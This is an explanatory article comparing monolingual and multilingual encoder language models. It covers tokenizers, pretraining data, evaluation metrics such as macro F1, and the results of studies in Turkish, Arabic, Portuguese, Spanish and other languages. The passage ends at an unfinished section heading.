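# Monolingual versus multilingual language models: when each performs better and why held-out test scores can mislead

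## What are monolingual and multilingual language models, and how are they scored?

A language model is a mathematical function that predicts missing or upcoming words in a text. Developers fit it to a large body of writing, and the regularities it captures are also useful for other tasks, such as separating spam from ordinary mail. A monolingual, or language-specific, model is trained on writing in one language, while a multilingual model is trained on writing in many. Multilingual models appeal to companies with users all over the world. *Lost in Translation* (Nicholas and Bhatia, 2023) describes how Meta uses one to detect harmful posts in over 100 languages.

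Someone who needs a model for Arabic or Portuguese can therefore choose between a monolingual and a multilingual one. An Arabic-only model uses all its capacity for Arabic. A multilingual model has to spread its capacity over many languages, but patterns from one language can help with another. Scores comparing the two on a given task may mislead, because the test examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (Röttger, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) compared both kinds of model on hate speech in Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic and Italian. The results on the ordinary test sets were quite different from those on an independent suite of test cases.

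### Encoders, pretraining and fine-tuning

The models in that study are encoders, which turn each piece of a text into a list of numbers called a vector. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), working at Google, set the pattern for encoders in *BERT*. In the smaller version of their model, also called BERT, each vector holds 768 numbers. Twelve layers revise the vectors in turn, and each layer mixes into every piece's vector some information from the pieces on both sides of it. The vector for "bank" therefore differs between a sentence about rivers and one about loans. Most chatbots run on decoders, which work from left to right and produce text one piece at a time.

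Pretraining, the long first stage of training, needs no human labels. Devlin and colleagues took 3.3 billion words of English books and Wikipedia, picked 15% of the word pieces at random and had the model predict them from the rest. Given "The minister resigned on ___ morning", the model assigns a probability to every piece in its vocabulary. The training error for that gap is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct piece, so the error is zero when p = 1 and grows as p shrinks. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole corpus many times.

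Devlin and colleagues replaced only 80% of the pieces picked for prediction with a blank marker. They replaced another 10% with a random piece and left the remaining 10% unchanged. Blank markers never occur in real text, and they wanted to reduce the resulting mismatch between pretraining and later use.

Fine-tuning turns the pretrained encoder into a classifier by training it on labelled examples, such as tweets that people have marked as hateful or not. The software puts a special marker in front of each tweet, and the encoder's final vector for that marker represents the whole tweet. A new output layer multiplies this vector by a small table of weights to get one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes and a vector of 768 numbers, the table adds 1,536 weights to BERT's existing 110 million. Training on the labels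 changes all of these weights.

This second stage takes little computing time. Devlin and colleagues estimated that anyone could repeat each of their results in an hour or less on a single Google AI chip, starting from the pretrained model.

Encoders are an old design by the standards of the field. Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) note in *MMBERT* that encoders are still the usual choice for classification when speed matters, and that they typically have under a billion parameters, while decoders have reached a trillion.

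### The models

Google also released a multilingual BERT, known as mBERT, which it pretrained on the 104 largest Wikipedias. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained Facebook's XLM-R on web pages in 100 languages, without using translations. Each training batch came from a single language, and they sampled languages with little text more often than their share of the data. A language with a thousandth as much text as another still supplied about one batch for every eight from the larger language.

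When XLM-R was more than six years old, Marone and colleagues still called it the state of the art among encoders covering as many languages. Their successor to it, mmBERT, covers more than 1,800 languages and beats XLM-R on average across the main benchmarks.

Barbieri, Espinosa Anke and Camacho-Collados (2021) created XLM-T by continuing the masked-word training of the smaller version of XLM-R on 198 million Twitter posts. The posts date from May 2018 to March 2020 and cover more than thirty languages. Röttger and colleagues chose XLM-T as the multilingual model for the five-language hate speech study because it strongly outperformed plain XLM-R in their first trials.

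In *AraBERT*, Antoun, Baly and Hajj (2020) pretrained a monolingual BERT on Arabic news from many countries. Souza, Nogueira and Lotufo (2019) introduced a Portuguese counterpart, BERTimbau, in *Portuguese Named Entity Recognition using BERT-CRF*. BERTimbau is not purely monolingual, because they started the smaller version from mBERT's weights and the larger one from English BERT's. They then discarded the old word vectors and trained for a million steps on Portuguese, according to *Advancing Neural Encoding of Portuguese with Transformer Albertina PT-* (2023). *BERTomelo* (2026), which presents a newer Portuguese encoder, reports that BERTimbau is still widely used.

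| Model | Languages | Pretraining text | Vocabulary (word pieces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 104 | Wikipedia | 119,547 |
| XLM-R | 100 | over 2 terabytes of web pages | 250,000 |
| XLM-T | 100, then 30+ | as XLM-R, plus 198 million tweets | 250,000 |
| AraBERT (first version) | 1 | 24 gigabytes of news | 64,000 |
| BERTimbau | 1, after a start from another model | 17.5 gigabytes of web pages | 30,000 |

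These models differ in more than the number of languages, so a difference in score between two released models can't be attributed to that number alone. For example, XLM-T's pretraining data included millions of tweets, while the first version of AraBERT's included news, which could matter a good deal when classifying tweets. Röttger and colleagues used AraBERT's second version.

### Tokenizers and fertility

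The last column of the table relates to the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into words and word pieces before the model processes it. These come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Frequent words usually have their own entries, and the tokenizer builds rarer ones from smaller pieces.

Suppose a language has the word *mirakolunda*, "in our gardens", made up of *mira* (garden), *kol* (plural), *un* (our) and *da* (in). The word and the language are invented, but Turkish and Finnish build words in this way. A tokenizer made for this language alone has room for long, common chunks and might cut the word in two:

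mirakol + unda

A tokenizer that serves a hundred languages has far fewer entries to spare for any one of them, and might cut it in five:

mi + ra + ko + lun + da

If the word appears in a sentence with three short words that both tokenizers leave whole, the language-specific tokenizer produces 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 pieces for four words, an average of 1.25. The shared one produces 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, an average of 2. This average number of pieces per word is the tokenizer's fertility. Its lowest possible value is 1, when every word is in the vocabulary.

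*Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026) points out that a tokenizer with twice the fertility fits only half as much text into the same input window. BERT accepts at most 512 pieces, which is about 410 words at a fertility of 1.25 pieces per word and 256 words at a fertility of 2. This hardly matters for tweets. The placement of the cuts may matter more. In the five-piece version, the cuts fall in places that mean nothing, so that *lun* straddles the plural and "our". Altinok (2026), in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, argues that such cuts weaken a model's access to grammatical cues. But she also warns that very low fertility can mean that the tokenizer stores whole words and hides the parts they share. Her example of a well-placed division is the Turkish *evlerimizden*, "from our houses", split into four pieces that match its four meaningful parts.

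Real tokenizers differ by about as much as the invented ones. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) measured the tokenizers of large generative models. The tokenizer from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, had a fertility of 1.3 for English and 1.7 for German. Czech and Polish ranged from 2.2 to 3.7. The old GPT-2 tokenizer split Hindi words into 7.5 pieces on average.

In *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020) found that the vocabulary of the encoder mBERT contains only 5.6% of AraBERT's 64,000 pieces, although Arabic is one of mBERT's 104 languages. They then swapped tokenizers between models to measure how much the missing pieces reduce accuracy.

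### Two amounts of data

Discussions of "low-resource" languages often conflate the amount of unlabelled text available for pretraining with the number of labelled examples available for fine-tuning. The two differ greatly in size. BERTimbau's pretraining corpus holds 3.53 million documents, many of them far longer than a tweet. The Portuguese hate speech dataset that Röttger and colleagues used holds 5,670 tweets, and they fine-tuned on samples of between 10 and 2,000 of them. Researchers can collect unlabelled text wherever people write online, but labelling requires paid readers who know the language, and reading hate speech can harm them.

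A language can have plenty of text but few labels. Nicholas and Bhatia count Spanish and Arabic as high-resource languages because both have a lot of text. Röttger and colleagues used small samples in the same two languages to imitate a setting where labels are scarce. A claim that monolingual models need "more data" is therefore nearly meaningless unless it's clear whether the data is text or labels.

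For multilingual models, the total amount of training text is also a poor guide to the amount in any single language. Rust and colleagues estimate that mBERT's Arabic training text was at most 327 million words of Wikipedia.

### Held-out and out-of-domain tests

Researchers usually score a classifier by splitting one labelled dataset. They train the model on most of it and keep the rest, the held-out test set, for a final test. Röttger and colleagues set aside 2,000 tweets per language for testing (1,000 for Arabic, where the dataset was small) and another few hundred for development. A model that had only memorised its training tweets would do badly on such a test.

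The model has not seen the held-out tweets before, but the same people collected them in the same way as the training tweets, and the same annotators labelled them under the same instructions. Researchers call such test material in-distribution, or in-domain. Out-of-domain material comes from a different source or differs in topic or style. For a model fine-tuned on tweets, examples include forum posts and the hand-written test cases of Multilingual HateCheck, the independent suite in the five-language study. Real use is nearly always out-of-domain to some degree, since the posts a moderation system judges next year will not be a random sample from a dataset collected in 2019.

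### Precision, recall and macro F1

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is a poor choice of single score for a classifier when one class is rare. In the Hindi dataset of the five-language study, only 12.3% of the tweets are hateful, so a program that never flags anything is right almost 88% of the time.

Take an invented test of 100 posts, 20 of them hateful:

| | Classifier answers "hateful" | Classifier answers "not hateful" |
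|---|---|---|
| Hateful (20) | 12 | 8 |
| Not hateful (80) | 4 | 76 |

For any class, let TP be the number of its members that the classifier finds, FP the number of outsiders that it wrongly puts in the class, and FN the number of members that it misses. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the hateful class, precision is 12/16 = 0.75, so three quarters of the flagged posts were hateful. Recall is 12/20 = 0.60, so the classifier missed 8 of the 20 hateful posts. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging every post or by flagging only the one it rates most likely to be hateful.

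For the other class, precision is 76/84 = 0.90, recall is 76/80 = 0.95 and F1 is 0.93.

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, here (0.67 + 0.93) / 2 = 0.80. Both classes count equally, although one is four times the size of the other. Accuracy on the same table is 88%, which makes the eight missed posts easy to overlook. Röttger and colleagues chose macro F1 because most of their test sets are unbalanced in this way.

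A program can score well above zero on macro F1 without reading the posts. One that labels all 100 posts "not hateful" has an F1 of 0 on the hateful class and 0.89 on the other, so its macro F1 is 0.44. Tossing a coin for each post gives about 0.45. If a share q of the posts is not hateful, the program that never flags anything scores q / (1 + q), which is about 0.47 for the Hindi tweets. On the Arabic part of Multilingual HateCheck, where most cases are hateful, Röttger and colleagues report 0.23 for the same baseline. A model with a macro F1 of 0.47 therefore only matches the baseline on the Hindi tweets but scores about twice the baseline on the Arabic cases.

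## Do monolingual encoders score higher on standard benchmarks, and why?

When Google released mBERT, many researchers suspected that it did worse in any one language than a BERT trained on that language alone. In *Is Multilingual BERT Fluent in Language Generation?*, Rönnqvist, Kanerva and colleagues (2019) tested this suspicion, which they knew mainly from "coffee break" discussions. They compared mBERT with English and German monolingual BERTs and called mBERT "clearly inferior".

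Their main evidence came from a gap-filling test that resembles pretraining. They hid 15% of the words in ordinary sentences and counted how often each model ranked the right word piece first. On English sentences, the English model scored 45.9% and mBERT 33.9%. On German sentences, the German model scored 43.9% and mBERT 28.1%. Since a wrong guess may still make sense, they also judged a sample by hand, and found that 88% of the English model's words fitted the sentence, against 72% of mBERT's. The difference was larger when they had the models write a short passage between two given sentences. Half of the English model's passages were original and on topic, but only 7% of mBERT's were. Over 90% of mBERT's either copied the surrounding text or made no sense.

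Encoders rarely generate text, though, and the results were mixed on a test closer to classification. A small classifier received the vector of an auxiliary verb, such as "has" or "will", and had to decide whether it was the main auxiliary of its sentence. The classifier scored higher with mBERT's vectors than with the monolingual model's in English (87.8% against 86.0%) but lower in German (95.3% against 97.3%). The English gap-filling comparison is also somewhat unfair to mBERT, which has to choose among 119,547 pieces, about four times as many as the English model, and predict capitalization, which the English model ignores.

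Rönnqvist and colleagues stressed that they had tested only one released model. They could not say whether multilingual training in general was the problem, because they could not afford to train their own multilingual models.

A year later, Rust and colleagues complained that research groups kept releasing monolingual BERT models based on anecdotal evidence. Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy had collected the published scores in an overview but had not verified them.

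### Nine languages and five tasks

Rust and colleagues therefore ran the comparison themselves in nine languages from eight language families. For each language they took an existing monolingual BERT and mBERT, and fine-tuned both in the same way on up to five tasks:

- named entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text
- sentiment analysis, mostly of film, product or hotel reviews
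- question answering, where the model has to find the words in a passage that answer a question
- dependency parsing, which means working out which other word each word in a sentence depends on, and how (as subject, object and so on)
- part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on

They fine-tuned each model three times from different random starting values and reported the test score of the run that did best on the development data. For question answering, they had only development data to score on.

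The table shows the monolingual model's score minus mBERT's, in points out of 100. Question answering uses F1, and parsing uses the labelled attachment score, which is the share of words that the model links to the right word with the right relation. The second column shows how much of the monolingual model's vocabulary also appears in mBERT's.

| Language | Vocabulary shared with mBERT | Entities | Sentiment | Questions | Parsing | Parts of speech |
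|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 14% | +3.8 | – | +4.0 | +5.7 | +2.2 |
| Turkish | 23% | −1.0 | +2.4 | +1.7 | +5.8 | +1.2 |
| Korean | 47% | +2.2 | +3.0 | +1.6 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Arabic | 6% | +1.1 | +0.5 | +1.8 | +1.8 | 0.0 |
| Russian | 21% | +1.0 | +0.2 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Chinese | 79% | +0.4 | +1.5 | 0.0 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| English | 66% | +0.3 | +1.8 | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Japanese | 99% | −1.0 | +0.2 | – | +0.7 | +0.3 |
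| Indonesian | 41% | −2.5 | +4.6 | −4.0 | −1.2 | −1.4 |

The monolingual model scored higher in 34 of the 43 comparisons and mBERT in seven, with two ties. The size of the difference depends heavily on the language. In Finnish parsing, the monolingual model scored 94.4 and mBERT 88.7, so mBERT made about twice as many mistakes. In Turkish parsing, the scores were 73.2 and 67.4. In Chinese, English and Japanese, most of the differences are below one point. Each test score comes from a single run, so a difference of a few tenths of a point means little.

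In Indonesian entity recognition, however, the multilingual mBERT scored 93.5 and the monolingual IndoBERT 91.0, even though IndoBERT's pretraining corpus contained far more Indonesian. Rust and colleagues suspect IndoBERT's tokenizer, which converts all text to lower case and so removes capital letters, a good clue to names. They later trained their own Indonesian model on Wikipedia alone, keeping the capitals, and it scored 92.5. This supports their suspicion, though mBERT still scored higher.

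All of these scores come from the same datasets as the training examples, so they cannot show any out-of-domain weaknesses.

### More text or a better tokenizer?

The languages at the top of the table have two things in common. First, their monolingual models were trained on more text in the language than mBERT was. mBERT's Turkish training text was at most 104 million words, and the Turkish model BERTurk had over 40 times as much. The Korean model had about twice as much Korean text as mBERT, and the ratios for Finnish and Arabic were in between. For English, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, the monolingual models and mBERT had similar amounts.

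mBERT's tokenizer also works worst for the languages at the top. Its fertility is much higher than the monolingual tokenizers' in Arabic, Finnish, Korean, Russian and Turkish, and about the same in English, Indonesian and Chinese. Russian gives a first hint of the tokenizer's separate effect, because the two models were trained on similar amounts of Russian text and only mBERT's tokenizer was clearly worse. The monolingual Russian model scored higher on every task, but by at most 1.4 points.

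To separate the two causes, Rust and colleagues first trained two new monolingual BERTs from scratch for each of five languages (Arabic, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean and Turkish). Both were trained on the language's Wikipedia, which is roughly the text that mBERT had. One used the language's own tokenizer and the other used mBERT's. Any difference between the two must come from the tokenizer, since the text and the training procedure are the same.

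They then modified mBERT by replacing its embedding layer, the table that holds a starting vector for each piece in the vocabulary, with one for the language-specific tokenizer. They trained the new vectors on the same Wikipedia text for 250,000 steps while keeping the rest of the model fixed. This extra training might help even without a new tokenizer, so they also made a control version in which they retrained the table for mBERT's own tokenizer.

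Three of the results show how differently the causes can combine:

| Model | Text in the language | Tokenizer | Turkish parsing | Finnish parsing | Korean questions (exact match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released monolingual model | larger corpus | own | 73.2 | 94.4 | 74.2 |
| New monolingual model | Wikipedia | own | 68.9 | 91.5 | 72.8 |
| New monolingual model | Wikipedia | mBERT's | 68.3 | 91.5 | 68.9 |
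| mBERT, retrained table | Wikipedia | own | 70.2 | 89.6 | 72.9 |
| mBERT, retrained table | Wikipedia | mBERT's | 69.2 | 89.4 | 69.3 |
| mBERT as released | Wikipedia | mBERT's | 67.4 | 88.7 | 69.7 |

In Korean question answering, the tokenizer matters most. Switching to a Korean tokenizer adds 3.9 points to the new monolingual model and 3.6 to mBERT, while the larger corpus adds another 1.4. In Turkish parsing, the larger corpus matters more, adding 4.3 points, while the tokenizer adds at most one point.

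Across languages and tasks, Rust and colleagues count 38 of 48 comparisons in which the monolingual tokenizer did better than mBERT's, though their published scores suggest that four of the 38 were exact ties. Korean was the only language in which the monolingual tokenizer did better in every comparison. The largest gain was in Indonesian question answering, where exact match rose from 67.0 to 73.1, while part-of-speech tagging scores hardly changed. In entity recognition, mBERT's tokenizer did as well or better in half of the comparisons, perhaps because names are rare words that any tokenizer has to split.

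The advantage seems to depend on which pieces are in the vocabulary, and it does not come from having more of them. The new monolingual models that used mBERT's tokenizer kept every piece that occurred in their training text, so they had between 60,000 and 79,000 entries. The Korean one had 66,268, while the model with the Korean tokenizer had 16,424 and still did better on all five tasks.

Rust and colleagues also report that mBERT improved in 20 of 24 cases when they gave it the language's own tokenizer, and they credit the tokenizer alone. This slightly overstates the tokenizer's effect, because the modified model also had 250,000 steps of extra training. In parsing, the average score over the five languages rose from 81.0 to 81.7 in a control model given only the extra training, and to 82.3 with the new tokenizer as well, so the extra training accounts for about half of the gain. In question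 answering, nearly all of the gain comes from the tokenizer.

Comparing the released monolingual models with the new ones trained only on Wikipedia shows the effect of more text. The released models did better in 18 of 24 cases, and four of the six exceptions were in Indonesian, where the missing capitals distort the comparison. In their abstract, Rust and colleagues call the tokenizer "equally important" to the amount of text. If Indonesian is left out, their scores support this for question answering, where the tokenizer and the extra text each add roughly two and a half points on average. For parsing, however, the tokenizer adds half a point and the text more than two.

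The same experiments come close to testing multilingual training itself. The new monolingual models and the modified mBERT had the same tokenizers and the same Wikipedia text in the target language, and differed mainly in whether the rest of the model had learned from one language or 104. Their averages over the five languages are almost equal:

| Task | New monolingual model | mBERT with the language's own tokenizer |
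|---|---|---|
| Entities | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| Sentiment | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| Questions (exact match) | 67.3 | 68.0 |
| Parsing | 82.0 | 82.3 |
| Parts of speech | 96.2 | 95.9 |

Finnish is an exception, since the monolingual model kept a lead of about two points in parsing. But Rust and colleagues trained their Finnish models slightly differently, by always hiding all the pieces of a word together, so multilingual training may not explain the gap. On the whole, the results support their conclusion that monolingual models "are not superior to multilingual ones per se", and that the released monolingual models did better because they were trained on more text and had better tokenizers.

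This suggested a remedy that takes less compute than pretraining a new model for each language. Rust and colleagues tried adapters, which are small sets of weights added to each layer of a pretrained model and trained while the original weights stay fixed. With adapters and a language-specific tokenizer, mBERT averaged 68.4 in question answering, just above the 68.0 of the released monolingual models. In parsing, it still trailed them by 2.7 points.

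Tokenizers may matter more in specialist writing, which has many long and unusual words. In *MDAPT*, Jørgensen, Hartmann and colleagues (2021) found that the gap in quality between monolingual tokenizers and mBERT's was larger in specialist text than in general text. They also compared the models on nine biomedical and financial datasets in seven languages. mBERT scored lower than the monolingual model on seven of the nine datasets, by between 0.2 points (in Portuguese, against BERTimbau) and 3.7 points. After they continued mBERT's pretraining on biomedical or financial text, it scored lower on only five. So some of the deficit was due to the subject matter of the training text, and mBERT could make up that part while remaining multilingual.

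### Encoders of 2025 and 2026

mBERT is now a weak representative of multilingual models. Most of the newer encoders follow the design of ModernBERT, an English model from 2024 that can take in 8,192 word pieces at once, sixteen times as many as BERT. Its wide adoption makes comparisons easier, because a monolingual and a multilingual model can now have the same architecture.

Monolingual and multilingual encoders can even match in the size that matters most, the number of parameters in the layers that process text. The multilingual mmBERT has 307 million parameters and the Turkish encoder TabiBERT has 149 million, but in *TabiBERT*, Türker, Kızıloğlu and colleagues (2025) show that almost all of the difference is in the embedding table. mmBERT's table has 256,000 vocabulary entries of 768 numbers each, or 197 million parameters, while TabiBERT's has 50,176 entries, or 39 million. The layers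 that process the text have about 110 million parameters in both models, and a Turkish sentence uses only a tiny part of either table.

| Benchmark | Language-specific model | Multilingual model | Architecture and layer size | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (GLUE) | ModernBERT 87.4 | mmBERT 86.3 | matched | not matched |
| Turkish (TabiBench) | TabiBERT 77.3 | mmBERT 79.0 | matched | not matched |
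| Spanish (EvalES) | MrBERT-es 89.8 | MrBERT 89.5 | matched | not matched |
| Catalan (CLUB) | MrBERT-ca 85.5 | MrBERT 84.3 | matched | not matched |

All of these differences are under two points, and in Turkish the multilingual model scores higher. The tokenizers also differ in every row, so the table shows how well the available models perform but not why their scores differ.

Marone and colleagues treated ModernBERT as an upper limit for mmBERT's performance in English. On GLUE, a set of short tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, mmBERT came within about a point of ModernBERT on average, while the older XLM-R was about four points behind. The largest difference was in judging whether sentences are grammatical, where ModernBERT scored 65.3 and mmBERT 61.9. On MTEB, a collection of tasks such as search and grouping similar texts, the two models scored almost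 the same, at 53.8 and 53.9.

mmBERT achieved this with much less English. ModernBERT's training text was two trillion tokens (word pieces) of English and code. mmBERT's came to three trillion, but English made up between 10% and 34% of it depending on the stage of training, so about a trillion at most. Still, English is the easiest case for a multilingual model, since no other language has so much good text. Marone and colleagues did not compare mmBERT with monolingual models in other languages.

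mmBERT beats XLM-R on average across languages but scores lower on entity recognition, with 58.2 against 61.4. Marone and colleagues think the likely cause is how their tokenizer handled the spaces before words during pretraining, which would be another sign of how much the tokenizer can matter.

### Turkish

The Turkish comparison is the most informative of the four because Turkish was one of the languages where mBERT did worst. Türker and colleagues trained TabiBERT from scratch and tested it on 27 datasets in eight categories, tuning every model's settings the same way. BERTurk, which had clearly beaten mBERT in parsing, averaged 75.7, while TabiBERT averaged 77.3 and mmBERT 79.0.

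| Category | BERTurk | TabiBERT | mmBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 83.4 | 83.4 | 82.5 |
| Entities and parts of speech | 93.7 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
| Sentence similarity | 85.3 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 84.3 | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| Question answering | 60.2 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| Academic texts | 69.0 | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| Search | 74.8 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Searching for program code | 54.5 | 57.0 | 66.0 |

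About two thirds of mmBERT's lead over TabiBERT comes from the last row, which is more about programming than Turkish. Without that row, mmBERT averages 80.8 and TabiBERT 80.2. Türker and colleagues fine-tuned each model once per dataset with its best settings, and they warn that differences below one point are only indicative. The two models therefore seem about equally good at Turkish.

Even that is a big change from mBERT's results, and mmBERT probably achieved it with far less Turkish text. TabiBERT's pretraining used a trillion tokens, about 87% of them Turkish, although this meant repeating its corpus more than eleven times. mmBERT's used three trillion, but Turkish makes up only about 1.3% of FineWeb-2, the web collection that supplied most of mmBERT's non-English text. Türker and colleagues attribute mmBERT's lead to its larger size and longer training. Size can't explain much if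 nearly all of the extra parameters are vocabulary entries, most of them for other languages. The longer training, including what mmBERT learned from English and code, seems a better explanation.

All but one of the Turkish models score above mmBERT in text classification, the category closest to hate speech detection. The best of them, YTU-Cosmos-BERT, reaches 84.3. One of the category's four datasets concerns hate speech about gender, but the category score is a poor measure of hate speech detection because Türker and colleagues weight the datasets by test set size, and more than nine in ten of the test examples are product reviews.

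These results also complicate the tokenizer explanation. mmBERT's tokenizer needs 41% more pieces than TabiBERT's for the same Turkish text, yet mmBERT has the highest average score. YTU-Cosmos-BERT has the lowest fertility of all and averages only 72.0. Türker and colleagues therefore treat fertility as a measure of efficiency, not a predictor of accuracy. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, which compared models that differed only in their tokenizers. Released models differ in other ways that can outweigh a poor tokenizer, so fertility alone is a bad basis for choosing between them. mmBERT's higher fertility still means that it needs more computation per text, and that its window of 8,192 pieces holds only as much Turkish as about 5,800 of TabiBERT's.

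A model's age can distort a comparison. BERTurk dates from 2020 and trails the newer TabiBERT and mmBERT by about ten points in question answering. Part of the gap may arise because BERTurk can read only 512 pieces at a time and misses the end of long passages. But when Türker and colleagues limited TabiBERT to 512 pieces on the longer of their two question-answering datasets, it still scored 70.3 against BERTurk's 63.3, so most of its lead must come from better training or design. Someone who compared only BERTurk with mmBERT could easily mistake five years of general progress for an advantage of multilingual training.

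The benchmark is limited because only ten of its 27 datasets were originally written in Turkish, and 15 are machine translations. Translated text contains fewer of the idioms and local references that a Turkish-only model might handle better.

### Spanish and Catalan

In *MrBERT*, Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues (2026) built Spanish and Catalan models from MrBERT, a multilingual model that covers 35 languages and code. For the Spanish version, they replaced the tokenizer with a Spanish one of about 50,000 tokens, kept the existing embeddings for tokens in both vocabularies, and continued pretraining on 615 billion tokens, half Spanish and half English. They trained the Catalan version on a further 47 billion tokens, half Catalan and half English.

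The Spanish version beat the base model on six of seven tasks, but only by 0.3 points on average. The Catalan version beat it on all seven, by 1.2 points on average. Its largest gain, from 84.0 to 86.9, was in deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A language with less text in the original training mix may gain more from having its own version, although two languages are too few to establish that.

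Tamayo and colleagues emphasise that these versions outperform the base model with half its parameters. As with TabiBERT, the reduction comes from the smaller vocabulary. The models need less storage, but the layers that process the text are no smaller. The gains could come from the new tokenizer or from the extra text. To tell which, they would have needed a control like the one for mBERT, in which the base model keeps its own tokenizer and receives the same further training.

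Their Spanish results also show how an average can mislead. XLM-R, an older multilingual model, averages 71.6, about 18 points below the Spanish MrBERT. Almost all of this gap comes from two classification tasks, on which XLM-R scored 47.7 and 21.9 while every other model scored above 86. Tamayo and colleagues attribute these scores to instability, which suggests that the fine-tuning failed. On the other five tasks, XLM-R is 2.9 points behind.

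### What counts as a monolingual model?

The Spanish and Catalan versions of MrBERT are "language-specific" only in a loose sense, since they began as a model of 35 languages and half of their later training text was English. Tamayo and colleagues got better results when they started the Catalan version from the Spanish one, so it was trained first on 35 languages, then on English and Spanish, and then on English and Catalan. Even TabiBERT, which was trained from scratch, had 13% English text, code and mathematics in its corpus.

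In *moBERTo*, Laitz, Almeida and colleagues (2026) turned ModernBERT, an English encoder, into a Portuguese one by continuing its pretraining on 60 billion tokens of Portuguese, far fewer than the two trillion tokens of English and code it was originally trained on. The resulting model retains much of its English ability and is in practice bilingual. The version with the original tokenizer scored 0.77 on GLUE, an English benchmark, compared with 0.78 for the original English BERT and 0.68 for BERTimbau.

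Laitz and colleagues write that multilingual models typically do worse than dedicated monolingual ones, but they did not test XLM-R, mmBERT or any other multilingual encoder. They compared moBERTo with the older BERTimbau. The best version of moBERTo is clearly better at ranking search results (0.53 against 0.47) and slightly better on a Portuguese translation of GLUE (0.70 against 0.68). BERTimbau is still better at finding names in Brazilian legal texts (0.90 against 0.87).

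Their controlled variants, all trained on the same Portuguese text, are more useful here. One repeats the tokenizer experiment with a modern encoder. Replacing the English tokenizer with a Portuguese one, and building the new tokens' vectors from the old ones, raised the entity recognition score from 0.84 to 0.87 and the classification average from 0.75 to 0.77, but lowered the score for searching long documents from 0.62 to 0.59. This broadly agrees with what Rust and colleagues found for mBERT, although their results were least consistent on entity recognition.

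Another variant started from random weights and so learned only from Portuguese. Compared with the version that started from English and used the same tokenizer, it was much worse at search, especially on long documents, where it scored 0.14 against 0.62. But it was slightly better at classification (0.77 against 0.75) and entity recognition (0.85 against 0.84). Starting from English therefore helped greatly with search but not with entity recognition or with classification, the category that includes hate speech detection.

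## How do the amount of text and the number of languages in pretraining change the answer?

mBERT had little text in many of its languages and a tokenizer that suited some of them badly. Developers can fix both problems without giving up multilingual training, by collecting more text and choosing a better vocabulary. But multilingual training may also have a cost of its own, since all the languages have to share a fixed number of weights. Its benefit, which researchers call transfer, is that text in one language can improve a model's performance in another. Whether the cost or the benefit is larger depends on how much text the target language has, how many other languages the model learns and how large it is.

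### The curse of multilinguality

Before building XLM-R, Conneau and colleagues trained smaller models on Wikipedia in 7 to 100 languages. All had the architecture of the smaller BERT and a vocabulary of 150,000 pieces. They tested the models on XNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in 15 languages. For each pair, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

Conneau and colleagues found that pretraining on 15 languages instead of 7 improved scores, especially in Swahili and Urdu, which had little text. Adding more languages after that lowered scores in every language, a loss they named the curse of multilinguality. Overall accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

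They then widened the model as they added languages, from 768 numbers per vector to 960 for 30 languages and 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language model matched the 7-language one, so the extra capacity made up for the extra languages. The 100-language model still performed worse. They blame the vocabulary, which had stayed at 150,000 pieces, leaving fewer for each language. In another experiment with 100 languages, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 pieces and narrowed the layers to keep the total number of parameters the same. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, so the tokenizer causes at least part of the curse.

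### Languages with very little text

A monolingual model for a language with little text has hardly any data to learn from. In *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, Wu and Dredze (2020) tested mBERT on entity recognition in 99 of its languages, and on part-of-speech tagging and parsing in 54. They ranked the languages by the size of their Wikipedias. The English file was 15.5 gigabytes and the Yoruba file was about 10 megabytes.

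In most languages, mBERT roughly matched or beat earlier systems that did not use BERT, but it did much worse in the 30% of languages with the smallest Wikipedias. In entity recognition, it fell more than ten points behind the earlier system in the languages with the very smallest Wikipedias. It also trailed that system in the languages with the largest, which Wu and Dredze took as a sign that those languages could benefit from monolingual pretraining.

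Wu and Dredze tested whether mBERT did poorly in small languages because the large languages were crowding them out. They trained monolingual BERTs from scratch on the Wikipedias of four small languages, Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yoruba. These models scored even lower than mBERT, although they also tried a smaller model and a smaller vocabulary. When they added text in a closely related language, the bilingual models beat the monolingual ones but still did worse than mBERT.

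The comparison with mBERT is somewhat unfair, because Wu and Dredze trained each of their models for only about 20 hours on a single graphics card. They trained their bilingual and monolingual models in the same way, so the advantage of the bilingual models is better evidence of transfer.

These results come from languages with tiny Wikipedias, but such languages can have much more text elsewhere. Mongolian had 6 million tokens in Wikipedia but 248 million in the web pages that Conneau and colleagues collected for XLM-R. They estimate that a BERT model usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text, and the Mongolian and Yoruba Wikipedias are much smaller than that. Someone with a web corpus may therefore be able to train a useful monolingual model where Wu and Dredze could not.

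### How much text are other languages worth?

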